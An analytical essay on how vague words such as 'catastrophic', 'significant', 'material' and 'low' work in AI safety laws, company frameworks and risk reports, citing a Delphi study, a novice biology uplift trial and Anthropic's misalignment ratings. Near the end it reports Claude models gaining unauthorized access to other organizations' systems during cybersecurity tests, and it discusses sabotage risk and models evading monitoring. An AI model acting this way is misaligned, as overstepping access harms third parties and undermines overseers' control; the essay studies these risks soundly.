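A law needs only one threshold, to separate what it covers from what it doesn't. Other documents use "catastrophic" for the top level of a scale, which also sets the meaning of the words for the lower levels.

Engineers have defined such words for decades. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has four categories of severity: negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill one person, or cause a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. It is critical if, for example, it could put three people in hospital. The British government's National Risk Register rates the impact of an emergency on five levels, from lowest to highest: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic.

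Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the most detailed scale for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The study had 272 participants and ran for three rounds from September to November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They could rate only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 (environmental harm) and 163 (lack of transparency) experts rated each risk.

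| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

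The scale has eight further columns, for harms such as damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms.

The table has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. "Severe" ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" originally began there. After six experts tried out the scale in a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the start of "catastrophic" to $100 billion, because some harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year, and earlier research on global catastrophes tended to start at $100 billion or above. They left the top of "severe" where it was and acknowledge the gap. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down, and which way the experts rounded would affect the study's main result.

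The scale's descriptions also reuse the words they are meant to define. The table describes a "severe" financial loss as ranging from "extreme" to "catastrophic loss", and a "substantial" one as ranging from "major" to "severe". These descriptions use the words in their ordinary sense, although the table is meant to give them fixed meanings.

The experts estimated that, if governments and companies take no further measures, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Assuming cost-effective safety measures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

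These are averages of personal estimates, and the makeup of the panel may have raised them. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments gave lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their lower threshold of a million deaths, compared with 800 million in one tournament. Nobody has asked the same people to estimate the risk under both definitions, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap would remain if the definitions matched.

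The Delphi scale's financial threshold is even more lenient. Dividing each definition's dollar figure by its number of victims gives the loss it treats as equivalent to one victim. This is $10 million for MIL-STD-882E, $20 million for SB 53, and $100 million for OpenAI if "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean 2,000 people and $200 billion. For the Delphi scale it is only $100,000, so an expert on the panel could reach "catastrophic" much more easily by thinking about money than about deaths. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, and the scale doesn't require it to come from a single incident. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps money because it is easier to count.

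The published percentages don't distinguish between a 10% chance of losing $100 billion over five years and a 10% chance of a million deaths, though these are very different claims. This weakens the argument that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be "intolerable" under many established risk frameworks. Saeri and colleagues cite guidelines for dam safety, where the central concern is loss of life. The comparison works only if "catastrophic" means a similar harm in both cases.

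MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, gives the 10% result as its first takeaway but defines "catastrophic" further down the page, so a casual reader may never reach the definition.

### An attack that kills 60 people

Suppose someone gets expert-level help from a frontier model to make a nerve agent, then releases it in a railway station. The attack kills sixty people, seriously injures nobody else, and causes $20 million in property damage. The table shows how each definition would classify it.

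| Definition | Term | Minimum number of people | Minimum loss | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | 1 death | $10 million | Yes |
| SB 53, final law | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | No |
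| RAISE Act, as first passed | Critical harm | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | No |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | Severe harm | 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | Over $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | No, it is "substantial" |
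| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Catastrophe | About 800 million deaths | None given | No |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic | None given | None given | Almost certainly not |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | None given | None given | Unclear |

The attack is two levels below "catastrophic" on the Delphi scale, but it is the kind of event that the laws in California and New York are meant to prevent.

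Changing a few details of the example would change how several of the definitions classify it. If the attack also left 50 people seriously injured, which is quite likely with a nerve agent, the total would be 110 and both of the older legal texts would cover it. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 therefore matters mostly for attacks that leave few survivors seriously injured. If the attacker got nothing from the model beyond what is in a public textbook, SB 53 wouldn't cover the attack. With 5,000 deaths, OpenAI's definition would apply, but the Delphi scale would move the attack up only to "severe", the level that also includes a disaster with 900,000 deaths.

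### "Catastrophic" and "existential"

An existential catastrophe usually means one that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. It differs from a very large disaster because the survivors of most disasters can rebuild, but writers on AI often group the two together. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk include both kinds, since the world might recover from one of them, the destabilization of global systems. Saeri and colleagues put "existential threat to humanity" in the same category as any event that kills more than a million people.

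That box covers everything from a disaster that kills a million people to human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many. A 1% chance of a million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of extinction comes to about 80 million, not counting the loss of future generations. Saeri and colleagues see a similar problem across their columns. They concede that a permanent authoritarian regime, which they list as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

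The forecasting tournament set a threshold for catastrophe and estimated extinction separately. Its participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Someone who reads that a risk has a "20% chance of being catastrophic" and imagines extinction would think the experts are far more worried than they are.

### Does a low threshold borrow the word's force?

A critic of SB 53 could say that it relies on this confusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports its case with AI-designed pandemics, models that escape human control and a public statement about the risk of extinction, but the bill's threshold for "catastrophic risk" is 51 injured people. The critic could call this what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, because it changes the word's meaning but keeps its power to alarm.

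This is partly right. The committee's examples are much larger than its threshold, and legislators don't need to cite the risk of extinction to justify a law about chemical attacks on railway stations. But the threshold is a minimum, so a law that covers a risk to 51 people also covers a risk to millions if the cause is on its list. Examples of much larger disasters are therefore relevant to the law.

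The threshold isn't low by the standards of ordinary English either. Newspapers regularly call an accident with 60 deaths catastrophic, and military engineers use the word for a single death. California's number looks low mainly to people used to how AI researchers talk. If anyone has moved the word away from its usual meaning, it is more likely to be Anthropic and the forecasters than the legislature.

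There is also some evidence from New York, whose legislature passed the RAISE Act with the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047 with the same term. Both bills won majorities without depending on the word "catastrophic". The word could still have won over some voters or made the governors more willing to sign, but there is no sign that it was essential.

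A low threshold also makes sense because SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. These duties are less burdensome than a ban, and they are most useful if they apply before a very large disaster happens. Newsom's remark about not waiting for a major catastrophe is consistent with this reasoning, although he was discussing the earlier bill and wasn't defending a particular threshold.

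A stronger objection is that SB 53 uses the same term, and imposes the same duties, for a risk that could injure 51 people and a risk that could kill everyone. A company can therefore report that it has assessed its "catastrophic risks" without making clear which it means.

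## "Significant", "meaningful" and "material" as tests of degree

SB 53 sets the number of victims that makes a risk catastrophic, but not how much the model must contribute to the harm. The model only has to "materially contribute" to it, and the risk has to be "material". Companies' safety frameworks similarly list dangerous things that a model might help people do, but define how much help is too much only with a word like "significantly" or "meaningful".

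The meaning of degree words such as "significant" depends on context, as it does for "tall". A tall six-year-old is shorter than a short basketball player, but listeners understand both descriptions because they know which group the speaker has in mind. To judge whether a model gives "significant" help, readers need to know what kind of help the writer means, what the writer compares it with, and how much is enough. Company policies often describe the help and the comparison but leave the required amount to context. People can judge whether a six-year-old is tall because they have seen many six-year-olds, but hardly anyone has a similar sense of the usual amount of help with making a nerve agent.

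When used as tests of degree, "significant", "meaningful", "material" and "substantial" are near-synonyms, and replacing one with another probably wouldn't change a policy's meaning. But "significant" is also a technical term in statistics, and "material" in law, so specialists may read more into these words than the writer intended.

### Three senses of "significant"

In statistics, a difference between two groups usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Whether it meets that test depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the difference. A rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 6.8% would easily be significant in a study with 500,000 people in each group, while a doubling of the rate probably wouldn't be in a study with 20 people in each group.

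In everyday use, a significant difference is one large enough to matter. A statistical test can't establish this, because whether a difference matters depends on the stakes. A rise of 0.2 percentage points is trivial in the share of students who pass a laboratory course, but not in the share of people who succeed in making a weapon that could kill a million.

In law, an amount is significant or material if it meets a statutory condition that triggers a duty or a penalty. A court usually makes the final decision, and it needn't require statistical significance. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued a company that hadn't told them about reports that its cold remedy had made some users lose their sense of smell. The company argued that the reports couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed,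 because reasonable investors may care about evidence that isn't statistically significant. The case was about securities law, so it doesn't settle what "material" means in a law about AI.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in such work. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

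For eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks without a teacher or written protocols. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The trial found no statistically significant uplift. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, the group using them would still do at least this well about three times in four.

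However, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder than they or their advisers expected. The internet group had five successes, so the language-model group would have needed at least 13, more than two and a half times the rate, to pass the usual 5% significance test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

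In the cell culture task, two similar estimates of uplift fell on opposite sides of the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Of the participants with language models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This estimated uplift of 1.25 times was "not significant" (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the estimated uplift of 1.28 times was "significant" (p = 0.025).

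Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. The probability that the models helped at all was 85.5%. Hong and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main test, but other results also suggest that the models helped. For example, participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

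"No significant uplift" is therefore true in the statistical sense, but whether the uplift matters in practice is unsettled. For the three central tasks together, the Bayesian estimate was that novices with language models succeeded 1.32 times as often as those with the internet alone, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices succeeded with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with language models, though the number could be anywhere from 45 to 155. Those 21 additional successes would hardly matter in a teaching laboratory, but they would matter enormously if each one gave someone a biological weapon.

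The trial didn't come close to testing that, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. People using newer models might also do better. Hong and colleagues also note that researchers don't agree on what counts as "meaningful" uplift for novices.

The trial's summary shows how easily a writer can slip from one sense to another. According to the summary, the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but brought a "modest" benefit. The main test showed only that the trial hadn't detected an effect, but "not substantially" sounds like a claim about the effect's size. An effect of 1.4 times may well be modest, but the interval runs up to 2.62, and few people would call it modest if a model made weapons work succeed more than twice as often.

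### The wording of the thresholds

Safety frameworks often use a degree word to define when a company has to act. Under what Anthropic calls its "if-then" commitments, the company adds stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of capability. When that condition contains "significantly", people who interpret the word differently will disagree about when the safeguards are due.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. "High" capabilities are those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a risk vector is a way the harm could happen. "Critical" capabilities present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". The table compares these with other thresholds in company policies and laws.

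| Threshold | Words of degree | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "significantly increase" | An internal advisory group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "meaningful risk" | As for "High" |
| Anthropic, known kinds of weapon | "significantly help" | Anthropic |
| SB 53 | "material" risk, "materially contribute" | The developer at first, then a court if California's attorney general sues |
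| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | "significant impact" | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | no "significant risk of harm" | The system's provider at first, then national authorities |

### What would count as "High" or "Critical"

OpenAI also gives each hazard a more specific description. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could do otherwise, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

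A trial like Hong and colleagues' is close to the right evidence, because their internet group also had to work without language models. The match is imperfect because OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in the field, while half of the participants studied something other than biology. Even a perfectly matched trial couldn't settle the question, because OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful".

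When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof can matter more than the choice of word. Suppose "meaningful" means at least a doubling of the success rate. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 2, so a doubling is neither established nor ruled out. A company that waits for proof of a doubling would leave its safeguards unchanged, while one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would strengthen them. If "meaningful" meant a tripling, both companies could leave their safeguards unchanged, because the interval excludes 3.

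OpenAI has at times taken the more cautious approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, reports that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, applied the same test in August to a forthcoming model, Astra.

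By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This explanation doesn't rely on "meaningful risk". "Many" and "well-protected" are still vague, but testers can count how many protected systems a model breaks into, and I don't see how they could count meaningful risks.

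OpenAI can also set a numerical threshold when there is an obvious unit. One of its tests for "Critical" self-improvement is whether a model causes a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Time is easy to measure, but for biological weapons the obvious unit would be the share of novices who succeed in making one, and no researcher can ethically run that experiment.

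The *Frontier Governance Framework* has another scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On its lowest tier, a model provides "minimal advantage" over search engines or "minor uplift", and on the next it provides "meaningful" assistance to novices. None of the tiers contains a quantity, although OpenAI says the system "quantifies" capabilities. The examples are more informative than these labels. A model on the lowest tier may give step-by-step instructions with specific parameters, while one on the second gives help similar to talking to an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere. With that description, two testers would look for the same thing, though they could disagree about whether an answer meets it.

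These wordings may change because OpenAI is revising the *Preparedness Framework*, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### How Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In May 2026, it revised the higher threshold in version 3.3 of its policy "to better track the threat model of concern". The old description focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new one requires that a model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

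This replaces a question about the amount of help with a comparison to a person. Testers could then give the same problems to a team with the model and a team with a leading specialist, and see whether the first team does as well. But people could still disagree about what "functionally" means, and very few specialists are good enough to serve as the standard.

ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. But the new wording seems harder to meet. If a model halves the time that a team of experts needs but can't replace any of them, most people would say it significantly assists the team, even though it doesn't substitute for a world-leading specialist. If Anthropic always had substitution in mind, the change clarifies what the company meant, but it still raises the threshold for everyone who had read the old words in their ordinary sense.

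The company decides for itself whether a model meets either threshold, although its policy also provides for outside experts to review its risk reports.

### "Material" and "significant" in the law

SB 53 does not define "material". A "material risk" could plausibly mean a risk that a reasonable person would take into account, or any risk that isn't trivial. Depending on who is asked, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outcome with 51 victims might be material on the first reading but not the second, or the reverse.

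"Materially contribute" raises a different difficulty, because it can be hard to tell whether a model caused a particular attack to succeed. If a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 40% to 44%, it causes about 40 extra successful attacks per thousand attackers, but nobody can tell whether any one of the successful attacks would have succeeded anyway. A court could ask instead whether the attacker relied on the model at an important step, and chat records would be good evidence of that. But a developer has to assess the risk before any attack, when it has only test results and estimates.

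The developer therefore applies the word first, in the framework that the law requires it to publish. OpenAI's framework for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats both "material" and "materially contribute" without explaining either. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but a vaguer framework is harder to break, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what a violation is.

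The EU's AI Act uses "significant" for two different purposes. Article 3(65) defines the "systemic risk" of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, partly by their "significant impact on the Union market". This impact may result from the models' reach or from harm to, for example, public health or safety. Elsewhere, the Act relies heavily on numbers to identify models with systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as having systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and one factor it considers is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

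These numbers are easy to check, but they measure danger only indirectly, because a model can be harmless with 10,000 business customers or dangerous with a single user.

The EU AI Act normally classifies AI systems as high-risk, and imposes extra duties, if they are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The final Act omits the European Parliament's draft definition of "significant risk" and instead lists four situations in which the exemption can apply, such as when the system performs a narrow procedural task or only improves the result of work a person has already finished.

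A program that sorts job applications by language could be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants probably couldn't. A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things like their performance or reliability, is never exempt. The provider decides first and must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, but a national authority can later overrule it. Neither has to estimate a probability of harm. The evidence they need is mostly a description of what the system does, which makes this the most practical of the thresholds compared here. However, a narrow procedural task can still do harm if the system gets it wrong.

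### How vague are the companies' commitments?

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the AI company Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of what individual frameworks lack is evidently feasible.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do, assess whether its plans are adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The vagueness extends beyond thresholds to major steps such as pausing development, for which most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company sets a threshold of "significant" uplift and promises to "consider" a pause, it can decide both whether the threshold has been met and whether to pause.

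Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors' models, a baseline that moves with each release, so even a precise degree word wouldn't help much. If each new model adds only a little to what rival models already provide, no company's contribution counts as significant, but the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 avoids this problem, at least for its threshold on biological and chemical weapons.

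The scoring criteria follow a proposal by Siméon Campos (one of Stelling's co-authors) and others, so the scores partly measure how closely companies agree with that proposal. The proposal draws on industries that have had decades to develop their rules, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. The ranking is also out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

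### In defence of open standards

Companies can reasonably defend words like "meaningful". Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. A rule is easier to apply, but it can be wrong for the situation, since a driver who keeps to the limit can still be reckless in fog. When nobody can measure a danger well, a standard such as "meaningful" lets people weigh all the evidence. OpenAI makes decisions about its thresholds through a "holistic judgment" of test results, expert opinion and the quality of the tests. Stelling and colleagues also accept that discretion "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty".

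Hong and colleagues' trial supports this defence. Before it began, forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the central tasks without language models and 27% with them. In the trial, about 7% completed them without the models and about 5% with them. Cell culture, however, proved much easier than expected. If a company had set a numerical threshold for these tasks in early 2025, it would have based the number on inaccurate forecasts.

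Concrete wording can also miss dangers that a vague word would catch. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the "High" threshold for cyberattacks for being "pretty vague", but also for requiring a model to automate things. A model might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything, and it would not meet a literal reading of the threshold. The general phrase "significantly increase existing risk vectors" would cover that model.

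These are good reasons to allow judgement, but not to make the company the only judge. Careful driving is a workable standard because courts apply it in public, give reasons, and follow earlier decisions, so its meaning becomes clearer with every case. An AI company applies its standard in private, to its own product, often with a launch date in mind. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

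A company can also clarify a word without replacing it with a number. OpenAI could keep "meaningful" and publish its reasoning each time it applies the word, including the size of effect it considered too small. After five or six such decisions, outsiders would have a fair idea of what OpenAI means by the word, and they would notice if OpenAI judged the next model more leniently.

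## Overall ratings such as "very low" and "critical" in AI risk reports

A threshold such as "significantly help" determines when a company has to add safeguards, while a risk rating is the company's judgment of how much danger remains with those safeguards in place. Since October 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend will contribute to a catastrophe.

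### One risk, seven documents

Anthropic (2025) first rated this risk in its report on Claude Opus 4, and rated it again for Opus 4.6 in the February 2026 risk report. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered the more capable Mythos Preview. The second risk report, published in August, covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Anthropic also mentions the rating in its system cards, such as the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

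| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | First risk report | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Update for Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Remains" low |
| July 2026 | System card for Opus 5 | "Very low", looking back at Fable 5 |
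| August 2026 | Second risk report | "Low" |
| September 2026 | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "Low rather than very low" |

Anthropic's risk rating rose to "low" in June, fell back to "very low" in July and rose again in August. Anthropic almost certainly didn't mean that the risk itself had changed this way, since the June and July cards both describe Fable 5.

A likelier explanation is that "low" has two uses. In the first, a very low risk is also a low risk, as a very cold day is also a cold day, so the June card was right. But if a forecaster changes "very cold" to "cold", listeners infer that it will be warmer, just as they infer "not catastrophic" from "severe". The change in August makes sense only if "low" has this second use and means "low, but no longer very low".

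Anthropic had already mixed the two uses in February. Three of the four ratings in its summary table were versions of "very low", but directly below the table Anthropic wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* later reported that the rating for automated research "stays" at "low", which matches the sentence below the February table but is higher than the "very low" in the table itself.

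Anthropic's definition of sabotage also changed between the two reports. In February, it included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation. According to thezvi, the August definition explicitly excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to a narrower risk, and the increase might have been larger under the old definition.

### What the labels stand for

In the summary of its February report, Anthropic doesn't give a probability or an amount of expected harm for any of the four ratings. After reading the August report, thezvi still didn't think "very low", "low" or "medium" had a strict definition, and called the conclusion "kind of vibey" for that reason.

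In February, Anthropic gave two examples of how likely it would consider sabotage under different conditions. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, it would consider such harm "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider the harm "highly plausible". These examples are more informative than the ratings because readers can compare them with what happens at the company. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. That is closer to the second example than the first, although Anthropic also uses automated systems to monitor much of this work.

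An undefined label can hide a large change in risk. Suppose that "very low" means less than 1 in 1,000. A risk could then rise about 90-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,100, and still be "very low". A much smaller increase, from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900, would change the label. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in April by adding "but higher than for previous models" to the label. Readers could then tell that the risk had risen, though not by how much.

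Each rating may also have to cover two quantities. Anthropic has committed to assessing both how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The first can be tiny when the second is large, because one more dangerous model adds little risk if rivals already offer several. The summary table has only one label for each category and doesn't show which quantity it describes.

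### Uncertainty and the August rating

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, although it wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It repeated this explanation in its September system card and attributed the uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during such tests.

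So the August label reflects both the danger and Anthropic's confidence in its assessment. In February, the company had stated the two separately for novel weapons, writing "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it raised the label itself because of the uncertainty. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or is less confident in its assessment.

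Uncertainty can be a good mathematical reason to raise a rating. Suppose a company is sure that the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. It then comes to think there is a 10% chance that its analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. Its best guess is still 1 in 10,000, but the average over both possibilities is about 1 in 900, or 11 times as high. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as an expected total of harm, so the average is the relevant figure. On this reading its two statements are compatible, because the arguments support "very low" if they are sound, and "low" allows for the chance that they aren't.

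The incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic knew its models, so The Next Web drew too sharp a contrast when it concluded that Anthropic raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". In one of the four incidents, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic discovered this only in August, so it didn't know about the break-in when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February.

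Anthropic also revised an earlier risk rating. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons hadn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to its models. Anthropic now rates the February risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low" instead of "very low", although it considers it very unlikely that this gap increased the risk in the real world. The rating changed mainly because the company had been overconfident, as it concluded that finding the gap makes similar undiscovered problems more likely.

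Anthropic's staff didn't all agree on the misalignment rating. The company let an instance of Mythos 5 read internal messages and documents and review a draft of the report. The model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A language model's account of other people's discussions is weak evidence of what they thought, but Anthropic chose to publish it. Without a definition of "low", outsiders can't know whether those people disagreed about the size of the risk or only about what to call it.

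### How several ratings combine

An overall rating often depends on several smaller ones. In the August report, Anthropic breaks each kind of misalignment risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It describes most of these factors in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

Suppose, to simplify, that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong and that a company calls the probability of each one "low". A reader who takes "low" to mean 5% gets 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. A reader who takes it to mean 20% gets 0.8%, or 1 in 125. The two readers differ by a factor of four on each probability but by a factor of 64 on the result. If four things had to go wrong, they would differ by a factor of 256.

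The result also shows that a label can mean different things at different points in the chain. Someone might reasonably call a 20% chance that one safeguard fails "low", but few people would use that word for a 1 in 125 chance of a global catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier failures. A model whose dangerous aims went undetected in every test is probably also better than average at evading monitoring. If three failures each have a 5% probability, but the third rises to 50% once the first two have happened, the combined probability is 0.125%, ten times the earlier figure. thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". He argues that if nobody has detected the misalignment, it is unlikely to have been mitigated.

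The total risk includes risk from misalignment that arises by itself and from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds in, so it can't be smaller than either. Anthropic rates the deliberate kind "low", so thezvi concludes that the total must be at least "low" and that the arguments couldn't have supported "very low".

He is right if "low" excludes "very low". Anthropic could reply that it used the word loosely here, as it did in June, to mean "low" or anything below it. That would remove the contradiction, but readers would have to guess at each step which meaning the company intended.

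Anthropic combines ratings in a third way when several arguments support the same claim. It concludes from four arguments that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", although it rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. A conclusion can legitimately be stronger than any single argument for it, just as four mediocre witnesses who agree can be convincing together.

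This works only if the arguments are independent. Someone might start with a probability of 50% and find four arguments, each of which would reduce it to 20% on its own. If the arguments are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.4%. But if they all assume that the models can't hide what they are doing, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the arguments are therefore worthless, the probability is above 5%. According to thezvi, Anthropic recognises this weakness and notes that many of its other claims would fail if the models turned out to have strong abilities to act covertly.

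### When a reviewer accepts the rating but not the evidence

In February Anthropic gave almost the same rating to sabotage and to automated research, the risk that AI makes science and technology advance dangerously fast. But the section on sabotage is 45 pages long, and the one on automated research is five.

METR (2026) reviewed the shorter section in May and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion. Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

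METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had given the same answer, up to about a sixth of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so contribute to the danger, before it could fully automate anyone's job.

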